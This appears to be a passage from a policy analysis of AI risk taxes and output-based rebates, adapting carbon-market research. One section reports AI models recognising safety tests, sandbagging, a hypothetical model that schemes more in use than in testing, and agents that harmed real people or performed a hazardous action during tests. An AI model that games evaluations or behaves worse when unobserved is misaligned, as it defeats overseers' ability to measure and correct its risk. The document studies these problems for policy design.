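Jensen and colleagues also consider cheaper compute for one developer only, which resembles a national rebate in an international race. Unless θ is low, a modest subsidy makes a disaster more likely, because the subsidised developer expands performance faster than safety. An enormous subsidy makes a disaster less likely, because rivals can hardly compete and the developer can spend its cheap compute on safety. This assumes that the developer values better performance only as a way to win.

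A rebate that never exceeds the tax can't make compute cheaper at home than it is for an untaxed foreign rival, so it can't give domestic developers the overwhelming lead that would let them relax.

A government may still believe that its own developers deserve help because they are more careful. Jensen and colleagues find that helping the more careful developer makes a disaster less likely if one developer thinks safety is much harder to achieve than its rival does and only the winner of the race can cause a disaster. If the two developers' beliefs differ only slightly, such help often makes a disaster more likely, because the other developer takes less care in order to keep up and the careful one may not be able to offset the added risk.

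These results were checked numerically for many parameter values but not proved, and developers in the model cannot enter or leave the race. Results can differ where customers care about safety. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), firms that build on an AI model bear some of the cost when it is unsafe, so its provider can charge more for a safer one. Subsidies in that setting raise both safety investment and profits, at public expense.

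### Where the safety compute comes from

A developer with a fixed number of chips has to take extra safety compute from its customers or from capability research. Gan's single-laboratory model compares the two sources by how much risk is removed for a given loss of service to customers. Taking compute from research gives safety knowledge more time to accumulate before each new capability arrives, but it delays better models and the point at which the research ends and frees its chips. In the baseline, taking compute from customers loses less service for the same reduction in risk if they would receive more than 63.5% of all compute once that research was finished. Below that share, some of the extra safety compute should come from research too.

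Gan does not study rebates, but a rebate per token would give the developer more reason to take the safety compute from capability research, because serving fewer tokens would reduce its rebate. Anthropic's accounts suggest that this might be the right direction. By Gan's reading, at least 73% of the company's compute spending goes to something other than paying customers, and at that level taking compute from research costs less than taking it from customers.

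The effect would not last if the rebate also helped the developer buy more chips, because the developer could then both serve more customers and train faster.

### Rebates that reward lower risk intensity

Böhringer and colleagues compare the lump-sum and output-based rebates with three that pay firms to cut emissions further. With risk in place of emissions, their conditions are:

| Rebate | Amount | Reward for each point cut per unit | Price |
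|---|---|---|---|
| Lump-sum | Fixed | τ | c + τμ |
| Output-based | τμ̄q | τ | c + τμ − τμ̄ |
| Abatement-based | s(E₀ − μq) | τ + s | c + (τ + s)μ |
| Intensity-based, per unit of output | z(m − μ)q | τ + z | c + τμ − z(m − μ) |
| Intensity-based, as a share of the tax | r(μ)τμq | τ(1 − r − r′μ) | c + τμ(1 − r) |

E₀ is a fixed baseline of total risk, m is the intensity below which a developer earns a rebate, and s and z are payments per point. r is the share of the tax returned, which rises as intensity falls, and r′ is the slope of r.

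**An abatement-based rebate** pays a developer for reducing its total risk, whether through safer output or lower sales. It restores the incentive to sell less, but it works like a higher tax and doesn't protect against foreign rivals. With s at $4, A would have to charge $10.00 per unit instead of $8.00. If A moved abroad, its domestic risk would fall by 250 million points a year, and the government would pay it $1 billion for leaving unless the rules excluded relocation.

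**An intensity-based rebate per unit of output** gives safer developers more per unit, and the total paid rises with sales. Suppose the government replaces the $1.60 rebate with one of $4 × (0.8 − μ) per unit. A receives $1.20 and pays a net $0.80. B receives $2.00 and gains a net $0.80. Their lowest prices are now $6.80 and $6.00, so B, the more careful developer, is cheaper, and both can undercut the foreign rival's price of $7.00.

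If A cuts its intensity by 0.1 points, it saves $0.40 in tax and receives another $0.40 in rebate. Both developers would therefore buy the safety testing that costs $0.50 per unit, which neither buys under the plain tax. If each point does $4 of harm, the testing costs more than the $0.40 of harm it prevents. If each point instead does $8 of harm and the legislature refuses to tax more than half of it, the combined $0.80 reward equals the harm prevented.

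For the industry of average developers, the result of the same comparison depends heavily on the true harm. The last row of the table uses a smaller payment, about $2.11 for each point below 0.7, so that the government pays out no more than it collects.

| Policy with a $4 tax | Intensity | Price | Total risk points | Loss if harm is $4 per point | Loss if harm is $8 per point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
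| Lump-sum rebate | 0.40 | $8.00 | 40.0 | $0 | $65.00 |
| Output-based rebate | 0.40 | $6.40 | 46.4 | $12.80 | $103.40 |
| Intensity-based, $4 × (0.8 − μ) | 0.10 | $5.80 | 12.2 | $97.40 | $51.20 |
| Intensity-based, self-financing | 0.24 | $7.20 | 26.1 | $21.20 | $30.70 |

If the harm is $4, the generous intensity-based rebate wastes as much as having no tax, because developers spend far too much on safety and sell too much. It is also expensive, because once developers reach an intensity of 0.1, the government collects $0.40 per unit and pays out $2.80.

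The self-financing version avoids the worst losses in both cases, but its price of $7.20 is above the foreign rival's. Safer production costs more, and as developers become safer, there is less tax to refund.

**A rebate that returns a share of the tax** resembles the British energy tax discount, except that the rebate grows as the firm becomes cleaner. Suppose the rebate rises steadily from nothing at an intensity of 0.8 to the whole tax at 0.3. Firm A, at 0.5, pays 40% of its $2.00 tax, or $0.80. Cutting its intensity to 0.4 lowers the payment to $0.32, which saves $0.48, compared with $0.40 under the plain tax. A further cut to 0.3 saves only the remaining $0.32.

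Böhringer and colleagues derive the general condition under which the extra incentive disappears. When relief rises steadily like this, that happens once a firm's intensity falls below half the level at which relief begins. Firms with different intensities also get different rewards for the same improvement, which makes the total reduction more expensive.

They simulated all five rebates for energy-intensive industries in the United States, with a carbon price of $28 a tonne and all the revenue from those industries returned to them. The reward for cutting a tonne stayed at $28 under the lump-sum and output-based rebates. It rose to about $120 under the abatement-based rebate, $160 under the intensity-based rebate per unit of output, and $150 under the rebate that returned a share of the tax.

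Output in these industries fell by about 1.75% with the lump-sum rebate and by nearly 4% with the abatement-based one. Both intensity-based rebates kept the loss below 1.75%. Emissions fell by about 10% with the lump-sum rebate and 25% with the abatement-based one, and the intensity-based rebates also cut emissions much more than the lump-sum one did.

The extra reductions raised the average cost across the economy to about $15 per tonne under the three newer rebates, compared with $12 under the other two. Böhringer and colleagues conclude that only another market failure, or political barriers to a better policy, could justify the higher cost. A risk tax held below the true harm would meet that condition. But intensity-based rebates also increase the reward for getting a favourable risk score, so they depend more on officials measuring risk reliably.

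### Refunds for safety spending

A government that can't measure risk well might refund what developers spend on safety. Hagem, Hoel and Sterner (2020), in *Refunding Emission Payments*, compare this approach with output-based refunds. Their example is Norway's fund for nitrogen oxides, which covers ships and offshore oil installations. Regulators considered continuous measurement at sea unrealistic and had no easy measure of output. The fund therefore uses its fees to help pay for equipment such as catalytic converters and cleaner engines.

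Firms that install equipment pay a smaller fee, and the refund covers part of the equipment's cost. The fee can therefore be lower than a plain tax and still achieve the same total reduction in emissions. Norway's fund charged ships 27% of the original tax.

Suppose the government refunds half of A's safety spending. The testing that costs $0.50 per unit then costs A only $0.25 after the refund and saves it $0.40 in tax, so A buys it. But A still pays $1.60 in tax per unit and has to charge $7.85, well above the foreign rival's price. The refund strengthens the incentive for safety but doesn't do much to keep production at home.

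It also rewards spending even when the spending makes no one safer. Hagem and colleagues warn that firms can overstate their costs and may choose projects whose true cost is hardest for officials to check. In Norway, the firms that benefited most would soon have refitted their ships anyway.

AI developers would have similar opportunities. Deleting dangerous training data, as Moonshot did, may cost so little that a developer would receive almost no refund for it, while a developer that ran an expensive but uninformative test would receive a large one. Safety research can also make a model more capable, and Gan notes that outsiders find it hard to tell safety research from capabilities research. A developer could therefore claim refunds for work it would have done anyway to improve its product.

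Hagem and colleagues also examine paying both kinds of refund at once. If firms are identical, and emissions rise less than proportionally when output and equipment grow together, a self-financing combination can achieve any chosen cut in emissions while keeping output at its untaxed level. Applying this to AI would require officials to both count tokens and audit safety budgets.

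## Measuring risk and setting the benchmark

An output-based rebate needs two figures for risk per unit of output: the developer's own risk intensity, which determines its tax, and the benchmark, which determines its rebate. Officials can't measure AI risk directly, so both figures would rest on a proxy, and a developer could lower its bill either by reducing the risk or by improving only its score on the proxy.

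A developer earns the same reward for a lower risk score whether it makes its model safer or only prepares the model for the official tests. Developer A sells 500 million units a year and pays $4 per risk point on each unit, so a score 0.1 points lower saves it $200 million a year. Lowering its risk intensity by that much through safety testing would cost $150 million. If A can get the same score for $20 million by preparing its model for the official tests, it will probably do that instead.

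### Candidate measures

Training compute alone is a poor guide. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) calls it a very imperfect proxy, further removed from risk than a model's capabilities, which are themselves imperfect. Some proposals therefore adjust it. For systems that developers run internally, Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, suggests

compute-at-risk = training compute × autonomy × reach

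Autonomy and reach run from 0 to 1, with 1 for the most autonomous or most widely deployed system in the sector. A developer can lower its score by connecting a model to few other systems before the assessment and to many afterwards. A fully isolated model would score almost nothing, so Mehta would set a minimum reach for very capable models and have officials repeat the assessment whenever a model's reach changes.

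Mehta also borrows a remedy from bank regulation. Banks that use their own models to calculate how risky their assets are can't report less than 72.5% of what a standard method gives. If a standard table put A's intensity at 0.5, A's own evaluations could lower the taxed figure only to 0.3625, which would cut its tax from $2.00 to $1.45 per unit. This floor limits what A can gain from evaluations that understate its risk. It also removes the reward for real improvements beyond that point, unless the standard table recognises them.

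Tests of dangerous capabilities measure the danger more directly, for example by checking whether a model can break into a computer system. But a developer can train its model to fail the tested tasks while still being able to do similar ones, and some models deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging. A capability score also leaves out who can use the model and what safeguards surround it. *Risk Tokens*, by the investor mhdempsey, proposes classifying and pricing the riskiest uses of a model instead. A developer that ran the classifier itself could pay less by making it less sensitive.

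Incident records count harm that has already happened, so they are a poor measure of the risk of catastrophes that have not. A developer can improve its record by looking less hard for incidents or by reporting fewer. Careful testing can even make a record worse than no testing would, because the tests themselves can cause incidents. The UK AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes an incident in which AI agents in one of the institute's own cyber tests acted against real people.

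Insurance premiums have the advantage that an insurer loses money if it underestimates the risk. But a premium reflects only the losses the policy covers, and a developer can lower it by buying less cover. A company worth $20 billion also has little reason to insure against a trillion-dollar disaster, because it could never pay the damages. The market for AI insurance is also limited. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) cites recent efforts by major insurers to exclude AI-related liabilities from corporate policies.

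Audits would look at the safeguards themselves. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) calls for outside auditors with deep, secure access to non-public information to assess a developer's practices and verify its safety claims. Auditors without that access can only grade documents. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores companies' written policies item by item. One company scored zero on the item about having people who can challenge management on risk because its policy didn't mention any, so it could raise that score by adding a paragraph to the policy.

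Officials could also count the hours that experts spend attacking a model to find its weaknesses. Mehta would weight each hour by the tester's independence and access, with provisional access weights of 1 for full access to the model's internals and 0.2 for prompting alone. Testers could still add hours by retesting weaknesses they already knew about, so Mehta recommends discounting duplicated work. More testing reduces uncertainty about a model but doesn't necessarily make it safer.

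### Risk-weighted permits and an error in the multiplier

In February 2026, Christoph, in *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, proposed tradable permits that combine compute with safety evaluations. A regulator would decide which training runs are high-stakes and cap the total compute for them, and developers would need permits for the compute they used. Independent evaluators would help set a risk multiplier for each developer:

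permits needed = training compute × risk multiplier

A run of 100 units of compute would need 80 permits at a multiplier of 0.8 and 120 at a multiplier of 1.2. Developers could trade permits, and the regulator would rely on random audits and escalating penalties.

Christoph favours measuring compute because officials can verify it, while judging a model's capabilities is subjective. But the multiplier brings those judgments back. It can also loosen the cap: if the number of permits is fixed and the average multiplier falls from 1 to 0.8, developers can use 25% more compute. That is reasonable if training has become a fifth less dangerous per unit of compute, but harmful if developers have only learned to please the evaluators. Christoph concedes that compute is not the same as harm and that developers might split up their runs to stay below the threshold.

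Auctioned permits would also not discourage relocation, so a government might combine the multiplier with a tax and a rebate. Suppose it charges $1 million for every 10^24 operations, times the multiplier. A developer's training run uses 10^26 operations and should have a multiplier of 1. As in the earlier example, the developer also receives $80 million in rebates on its tokens.

| Multiplier assigned | Tax | Rebate | Net payment |
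|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | $120 million | $80 million | $40 million |
| 1.0 (correct) | $100 million | $80 million | $20 million |
| 0.8 | $80 million | $80 million | $0 |
| 0.6 | $60 million | $80 million | −$20 million |

A 20% error in the multiplier changes the developer's tax by 20%, or $20 million, with or without the rebate. After the rebate, that is enough to either double the net payment or cancel it. Because the rebate brings most developers' net payments close to zero, fairly small errors determine which of them pay and which receive money.

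Errors in measuring intensity cancel out if they are the same for every developer and the benchmark is the sector average, but not if they favour one developer. For example, if officials understate every developer's intensity by 0.1 points, the tax and the rebate both fall by $0.40 per unit, and nobody's net payment changes.

Faivre and Cen would use test results more simply, by exempting firms or lowering their tax when their systems do well on specified benchmarks. Here "benchmark" is used as in computer science, to mean a standard test, which might measure safety, fairness or privacy. The tax would then fall mainly on systems that miss a public standard. Faivre and Cen warn that officials would have to choose the tests and pass marks carefully, update them and watch for firms gaming them.

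A pass mark also creates a notch. If A needs 90% on a safety test to be exempt, raising its score from 89% to 90% saves it the whole $2.00 per unit, and any further improvement saves nothing. A tax that fell gradually as the score rose would avoid the notch, but A could still prepare for the test. If fairness or privacy scores counted towards relief from a tax on catastrophic risk, a developer could get the relief without making a catastrophe less likely.

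### How well tests predict behaviour in use

AI models can recognise that they are being tested, which adds to the old problem of preparing for tests. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models transcripts from safety and capability tests and from real use, and asked which were which. For a randomly chosen transcript of each kind, the models rated the test as more test-like 76–89% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. In all three families of closed models, the newest model did best. Li and colleagues treat these figures as an upper bound, because a model that can spot a test when asked may not think about it otherwise.

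Models sometimes notice that they are being tested without being prompted. Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues (2026), in *The Evaluation Differential*, review Anthropic's studies of what its models represent internally. Anthropic found signs of test recognition in about 26% of problems in a well-known coding test and 16% of a test of destructive coding, compared with less than 1% of real conversations.

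It is less clear whether recognition changes behaviour. When OpenAI and Apollo Research suppressed a model's reasoning about its situation, it acted covertly more often, which suggests that recognition had been improving its scores. *SayDo* (2026), which tests models that control robots, reports mixed results. One model acted unsafely in 24% of the runs in which it suspected a test and 39% of the others, yet the suspicion had no systematic effect on outcomes. In one run the model concluded that it was probably being tested, guessed that the testers wanted it to carry out a hazardous pour, and carried it out.

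To illustrate how large the error could be, Vishwarupe and colleagues describe a hypothetical model that schemes in 5% of test runs but 25% of the time in use. If testing understated A's true intensity of 0.5 by the same proportion, officials would record 0.1. A would then owe $0.40 per unit instead of $2.00, and after the $1.60 rebate the government would pay it $1.20 per unit sold.

The sector average would correct this error only if all models had it to the same degree. Li and colleagues' results suggest that newer models may have more of it, so the error could favour the most capable models, which a risk tax most needs to reach. Developers may cause it without intending to. OpenAI and Apollo's training against scheming reduced covert behaviour in tests but also made the models more aware of their situation, so part of the improvement may have come from recognising the tests, and a tax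 on the score would reward that part too.

One precaution is to give a model the same task in two settings, one that looks like a test and one that resembles ordinary use, and to tax the worse result. Vishwarupe and colleagues propose auditing the difference between the two results, and prove that an average score can't reveal it. A model that always behaves well in tests and never in use has the same average as one that behaves well half the time in both. But auditors can't make this comparison for tasks that exist only as tests, which probably include many of those used to test for catastrophic abilities.

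Some models may also lack a score because testing has been interrupted. The AI Security Institute paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after its incident and could resume most of its testing only around the start of October 2026. A tax law would therefore need a default score for untested models. If that score were low, developers would gain by delaying the test.

### When developers and officials disagree about the risk

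Even with good tests, people disagree about how dangerous a model is. Guerreiro and colleagues argue that corrective taxes fail under such disagreement, because developers tend to be more optimistic than society and officials can't observe developers' beliefs.

The developer's own risk estimate matters most clearly under a tax on harm that has already occurred. Suppose officials estimate a 1% chance that a model will do $10 billion of damage, an expected harm of $100 million, while its developer puts the chance at 0.1% and so expects to pay only $10 million. If releasing the model would earn $50 million, the developer will release it, even though the officials' estimate implies an expected net loss to society of $50 million. Limited liability makes this worse, since a company worth $2 billion can't pay for $10 billion of damage.

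Charging the officials' estimate of $100 million in advance would stop that release. The risk tax in the earlier examples works this way, so it avoids the first problem. But Guerreiro and colleagues find a second problem, which arises when developers test a new model on a limited group of users. A larger trial is more likely to reveal the danger, but it also exposes more people to it. Suppose the model is worth $50 million if the trial goes well and nothing otherwise. Officials who see a 20% chance of success value the information at $10 million, while a developer who sees an 80% chance values it at $40 million and wants a larger trial than they do.

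Officials could correct this with a higher tax on more optimistic developers, but every developer would then claim to be pessimistic. If they charged everyone the same rate per user, the most optimistic developers would still run trials that were too large, and the most cautious would run trials that were too small.

Guerreiro and colleagues therefore recommend a rule in two stages:

1. If the uncertainty is low, officials allow full release. If it is high, they limit the number of users in the first period.
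2. After seeing the results, they either approve full release or order the developer to withdraw the model.

In the model, every developer is at least as optimistic as society, so each wants a trial at least as large as officials allow. They all therefore run the largest trial allowed, and officials don't need to know what any of them believes. Anthropic voluntarily set a similar limit in April 2026, when it gave a restricted group access to its Claude Mythos model before any wider release.

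The argument against taxes applies only to those with a constant rate per user, which Guerreiro and colleagues compare with the rule. They show that a tax or subsidy with a sudden jump could have the same effect as the rule. One example is a subsidy for developers that choose the right size of trial, set high enough that all developers accept it.

A rebate could serve as that subsidy. The government would pay it only to developers that kept a new model's first release within the limit and handed over the results. Officials would then use those results to set the model's risk intensity. Developer A would wait for approval if the three-month delay cost it $300 million in profit and skipping the trial cost it $800 million in rebates.

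However, threatening to withhold the rebate conflicts with its original purpose. Without the rebate, A would owe the full $1.0 billion a year, and it would leave because moving costs it the equivalent of only $0.5 billion a year. The condition would therefore work best on developers that can't easily move, which are the ones that least need a rebate.

The two-stage rule also depends on being able to withdraw an AI model. For irreversible releases, such as published weights, the rule becomes a single decision to allow or forbid. The analysis starts when the developer has a finished product, so it leaves out danger during training. A small trial might also easily miss a rare catastrophe.

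### Average, best tenth or fixed standard

After scoring each developer, officials have to choose the benchmark. Carbon markets have set it at 90% of an industry's average or at the level of its best tenth, and *AI Cap-and-Trade* mentions both as models for AI. Suppose A and B, with intensities of 0.5 and 0.3, represent the industry, and its best tenth averages 0.2.

| Benchmark | Rebate per unit | A's net payment | B's net payment | Lowest price for A or B |
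|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sector average (0.40) | $1.60 | $0.40 | −$0.40 | $6.40 |
| 90% of average (0.36) | $1.44 | $0.56 | −$0.24 | $6.56 |
| Best tenth (0.20) | $0.80 | $1.20 | $0.40 | $7.20 |

The first two benchmarks let A and B undercut the foreign rival's price of $7.00, but the third doesn't. If the benchmark is fixed, a firm gains the same $4 for each point of risk it removes under all three, so the choice mainly affects prices and public money. None of the three is based on an estimate of leakage. In the earlier example, leakage justified a rebate of only $0.72, or a benchmark of 0.18, so the best-tenth benchmark is close to the right level by coincidence.

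Benchmarks based on the average or the best tenth work better in an industry with hundreds of plants. With about ten leading developers, the best tenth is a single company. If that company became safer, it would lower everyone's rebate, including its own. If officials had misjudged the risk of its model, they would set the wrong rebate for the whole industry.

The average has a similar fault. If A and B each produce half the output and the average adjusts at once, a cut of 0.1 points in A's intensity lowers the benchmark by 0.05. A saves $0.40 in tax but loses $0.20 in rebate, so it would no longer buy the $0.30 of testing needed for the cut. If A produced only a fifth of the industry's output, it would keep $0.32 and still buy the testing. Officials could restore the full reward by basing each developer's benchmark only on its competitors' scores, but a developer would then gain whenever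 a competitor looked more dangerous.

No developer can change a fixed benchmark by its own conduct, although it may lobby over the level. But it is hard to find a level that will last, because the industry's average risk can change. If the average fell from 0.4 to 0.2 while the benchmark stayed at 0.4, the government would collect $0.80 per unit and pay out $1.60 in rebates. If more capable models raised the average to 0.8, developers would pay a net $1.60 per unit and many would lose business to foreign rivals.

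There is also little agreement yet on what the standard should be. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (October 2026), the AI Security Institute warns that progress has outpaced several practices for managing risk. The institute hopes to help develop best practice that could later inform formal technical standards.

### Updating the benchmark

Any benchmark becomes outdated. Lowering it as companies become safer saves public money, but each improvement then costs them part of their future rebates.

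Suppose A can pay $1.00 per unit of yearly output for a one-off change to its training that lowers its intensity by 0.1 points for five years. A's undiscounted gain over those years depends on how the government updates the benchmark.

| Benchmark | A's gain per unit of yearly output |
|---|---|
| Fixed, or falling on a schedule set in advance | $2.00 |
| Last year's sector average, A has a fifth of output | $1.68 |
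| Last year's sector average, A has half of output | $1.20 |
| A's own intensity last year | $0.40 |

In the last row, A saves $0.40 in tax in the first year. After that, its rebate is also $0.40 lower, which cancels the tax saving, so A doesn't make the change. A does make the change under the other rules.

Frequent updates bring the penalty sooner. If the government reset A's benchmark to A's own record every quarter, A would gain only $0.10. But a benchmark that is updated too rarely can become outdated. Mehta wants safety requirements to follow AI progress over weeks or a few quarters, because banking's cycles of several years would be too slow. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes that compute thresholds may need very frequent updates because algorithms are improving so quickly.

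Measuring risk relative to the leading model would keep the scale current automatically, but it would distort a tax. On Mehta's scale, a model with an autonomy factor of 0.8 would drop to 0.4 if a rival released one twice as autonomous as the previous leader. Its compute-at-risk and the tax on it would halve, even though the model was as dangerous as before. The new leader would score 1, as the previous leader had, despite being twice as autonomous.

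A government could avoid most of these problems by updating the tests often and updating the benchmark on a schedule announced in advance. New tests are harder to prepare for, and developers keep the full reward for improving if the schedule doesn't depend on their results. Officials would have to run some older models through each new test to keep the scores comparable. If a model that scored 0.5 on the old test scored 0.6 on the new one, they would scale the new scores down by a sixth. Otherwise a harder test would raise every developer's tax by a fifth even though the danger hadn't changed.

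## How leading developers could capture the rebate

A developer captures a rebate when it receives more than is needed to stop it from relocating, or when it uses the scheme to escape part of the pressure to reduce risk. It can do this by lobbying, but under a share-based refund a large developer doesn't need to, because its size alone weakens the tax.

### Market share and the reward for cutting risk

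Under a share-based refund, each developer's rebate is τμ̄q, as in the profit model. But μ̄ is now the industry's actual average intensity, and a large developer's own risk makes up much of that average. *Market Power and Output-Based Refunding of Environmental Policy Revenues* (Fischer, 2003) analyzes the consequences of this influence.

Let s be the developer's share of the industry's output. If it lowers its intensity by one point, it saves τ in tax on each unit it sells. But the industry's average falls by s points, so its rebate falls by τs per unit. The reward it keeps is

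τ − τs = τ(1 − s)

An extra unit of output adds τμ to the developer's tax and earns it τμ̄. The unit also shifts the industry's average slightly, which changes the developer's rebate on everything it sells by τs(μ − μ̄) in total. The net tax on one more unit is therefore

τμ − τμ̄ − τs(μ − μ̄) = τ(1 − s)(μ − μ̄)

A large developer that is riskier than average therefore pays less for growing than a small one with the same intensity. A monopolist, with s = 1, gets all of its own tax back, so the tax gives it no reason to reduce risk.

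Suppose three developers produce 50%, 30% and 20% of output, and each has the same costs of cutting risk as the average developer in the earlier example. The tax is $4 per point.

| Share of output | Reward per point cut | Intensity with share-based refund | Intensity with fixed benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $2.00 (50% of τ) | 0.55 | 0.40 |
| 30% | $2.80 (70% of τ) | 0.49 | 0.40 |
| 20% | $3.20 (80% of τ) | 0.46 | 0.40 |
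| Industry average | $2.48 (62% of τ) | 0.51 | 0.40 |

Only the smallest of the three developers would find it worthwhile to buy safety testing that costs $0.30 per unit and removes 0.1 points. The industry loses 38% of the cut in intensity that the tax would otherwise cause. In this example, that figure is the sum of the squared market shares (0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04), which competition authorities also use to measure concentration.

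Most of the harm comes from the weaker reward for removing points, which a higher tax can correct. The legislature could bring the average back to 0.40 by raising the tax to about $6.45. The largest developer would then pay up to $3.23 to remove a point and the smallest up to $5.16, so the industry would spend about 4% more on safety than the same result requires.

Fischer compares the refund with a fixed subsidy in a Cournot duopoly, a model in which two firms sell the same product and each chooses its output taking the other's as given. At the same tax rate, the refund leads both firms to pollute more per unit and to sell more. Doubling the tax removes the difference if the firms are identical, but no tax rate does if one has lower costs and a larger market share. With unequal firms, the refund leads to more output, more total emissions and higher spending on cutting them, even when average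 emissions per unit are the same. The published version, Fischer (2011), adds that overall costs are higher too. Firms that have to choose their technology before their output keep slightly more of the incentive to cut emissions, because each wants a larger net refund to help it compete. If the firms are identical, they keep nine-sixteenths of the incentive instead of half.

Sweden avoided the problem by putting about 250 plants from several industries into one scheme. No producer had more than about 2% of the refunded output, so each kept at least about 98% of the incentive.

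AI is far more concentrated. According to Menlo Ventures' *2026: The State of Enterprise AI* (2026), Anthropic receives 55% of what businesses spend on access to language models through APIs, OpenAI 31% and Google 9%. If a government refunded a risk tax in those proportions, Anthropic would keep 45% of the tax's incentive to cut risk, OpenAI 69% and Google 91%. A year earlier Anthropic's share was 40%, which would have left it 60% of the incentive. Its growth would therefore have weakened the tax's incentive for the company by a quarter without any change in the rules.

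Menlo Ventures has invested in Anthropic, and other measures give very different shares. Of the 162 businesses that named their main platform for building AI agents in one survey, 33% named OpenAI, 24% Google and 11% Anthropic (Marshall 2026, *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary*). The survey counts customers rather than sales, so it is a poor guide to output. But the gap between 55% and 11% shows how much would depend on which product counted under the law.

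A developer's net payment would also depend on who shares the refund. Per unit of output, it is τ(1 − s) multiplied by the difference between the developer's intensity and its competitors', where τ is the tax rate and s is the developer's share of output in the scheme. With τ at $4 and an intensity of 0.5 against their 0.3, a developer pays $0.64 per unit if its share is 20% and $0.32 if its share is 60%. A risky leader would therefore gain from rules that excluded its smaller competitors, and could present a request for such rules as relief for small business.

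### Who receives the money

A per-unit rebate follows sales, so on Menlo's figures three companies would collect about 95% of a rebate on this business. If the tax falls on use, the same companies would also pay most of it, so their share of the rebate wouldn't by itself be capture. With a tax on training, a developer would pay before it had anything to sell, and so before it could collect a rebate.

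Suppose an established developer and a start-up each owe $100 million on a training run. The established developer still sells its previous models and receives $80 million in rebates that year, so it pays a net $20 million, while the start-up pays the full $100 million. If the start-up reaches the same sales two years later, it receives the same $80 million, but if its investors require a 20% annual return, that rebate is worth about $56 million on the day it pays the tax. If it has a one-in-four chance of reaching those sales, the rebate is worth about $14 million.

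Fischer's model has a fixed number of firms, so it can't show how many start-ups this would deter. A tax on use removes the timing problem, and the rebate can even attract riskier entrants, as in the profit model.

Market power also lets developers keep part of a rebate meant to lower prices. In Fischer's duopoly model, when both firms' cost per extra unit falls, the price falls by two-thirds as much. A $1.60 rebate would lower the price by $1.07, and the firms would keep the other 53 cents. If both were short of chips and couldn't serve more customers, they would have no reason to lower prices. A company that can refuse discounts is also unlikely to pass on a whole rebate. The Information's *How Anthropic and OpenAI Are Fighting for Enterprise Spending* describes Anthropic taking a hard line on discounts once customers have used up the tokens they bought, while OpenAI is more flexible.

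One argument for the rebate is that firms with market power sell too little, and Fischer notes that a subsidy to output can correct this. But the rebate would be the right size for this purpose only by chance, because the right subsidy depends on how customers respond to price, whereas the rebate depends on how much risk tax the industry pays.

### Output that exists for the rebate

At actual token prices, companies would have a stronger incentive to inflate output than in the earlier examples. *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍* (岳, 2026), a Chinese news report on Menlo's findings, puts the average price of a million tokens at about 70 cents for closed models and 13 cents for open ones. In the earlier example, the $1.60 rebate was a quarter of the $6.40 price. A rebate of a quarter of the 70-cent price would be 17.5 cents per million tokens, which is more than the average open-model price. A company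 could run an open model, give its output away and still profit. Chinese models account for 89% of American businesses' spending on open models, so much of the rebate money would support the use of models whose developers had paid no risk tax.

Leading developers could capture the rebate less crudely by having their own AI agents use more tokens than a task needs. Menlo Ventures reports that agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, account for 80% of the tokens on the platform OpenRouter. Annual sales of the leading laboratories' own coding agents grew from $1 billion to $24 billion in a year. A developer that sells both the agent and the model decides how many tokens a task takes. A separate software company that buys those tokens will object to waste, but a customer paying a flat subscription won't. Limiting the rebate to sales to unaffiliated customers doesn't help,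 because these subscribers are unaffiliated.

Under a share-based refund, a developer that inflates its output takes money from its competitors rather than the treasury. Suppose the three developers share a $1 billion refund and the largest adds 20% to its output with useless tokens. Its share rises from 50% to 54.5%, which takes $45 million from the other two. If the tax also falls on each token, a developer of average risk gains nothing by doing this, because the extra tax equals the extra refund. Inflating output works best when the government taxes training but bases the refund on use. Reciprocal sales between a developer and the cloud companies that invest in it would also increase its share, and a start-up has fewer such partners.

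### Windfall profits in the EU carbon market

The EU carbon market offers the best measurements of what industry can gain from relief against leakage. De Bruyn, Juijn and Schep (2021), in *Additional profits of sectors and firms from the EU ETS 2008-2019*, estimate that 15 industries in 19 countries made between €30 billion and more than €50 billion in extra profit over those years. The profits came from three sources:

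| Source | Extra profit |
|---|---|
| Raising prices to cover the cost of allowances that firms had received free | €26–46 billion |
| Using cheaper foreign carbon credits and keeping or selling EU allowances | €3 billion |
| Receiving more free allowances than the industries needed | €1.6 billion |

The largest item is ordinary pricing, though it may look like fraud. A steelmaker that uses a free €20 allowance gives up the €20 it could have earned by selling the allowance. The allowance is therefore a cost of making another tonne of steel. If competitors face the same cost, the market price rises, and customers pay for an allowance the steelmaker received for free.

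Refineries are the clearest case. Carbon Market Watch's *The Phantom Leakage* (2021) shows that they received too few allowances and had to spend about €1.8 billion buying more, yet gained up to €12.5 billion from higher prices. Cement makers gained about €3 billion from surplus allowances alone.

Carbon Market Watch, which campaigns against free allowances, commissioned the estimates. They depend heavily on how much of the carbon cost firms passed on to customers. De Bruyn and colleagues chose cautious figures and subtracted the profits firms lost when higher prices drove customers away, and they still found a net gain for every industry. Earlier research for the European Commission, described in Oeko-Institut's *Ex-post investigation of cost pass-through in the EU ETS*, also found that makers of cement, steel, fuel and fertiliser passed on carbon costs, though CE Delft, the consultancy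 behind the 2021 estimates, took part in that research too.

If firms could profit from raising prices despite losing sales, they faced weaker foreign competition than their free allowances implied. But about nine-tenths of the windfall depended on allowances that weren't tied to current output. When producing another tonne of steel earns a firm another free allowance, that allowance offsets the tonne's carbon cost, so the price hardly rises. De Bruyn and colleagues agree that tying allowances to actual output would solve part of the problem but would encourage overproduction. A per-token AI rebate should therefore produce smaller windfalls of this kind, though developers with market power could still keep some of the rebate.

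Surplus allowances are the more relevant warning for AI. Cement output collapsed after 2008, but allocations based on earlier years stayed high. A benchmark set when models were riskier would similarly give developers rebates for risk they no longer create.

### Influence over the rules

A rebate gives developers a strong interest in small technical decisions. Raising the benchmark by 0.01 points adds 4 cents to the rebate on each unit, which is worth $20 million a year to a developer selling 500 million units. Because there are so few large developers, each receives enough of the gain to make lobbying worthwhile even if its competitors contribute nothing.

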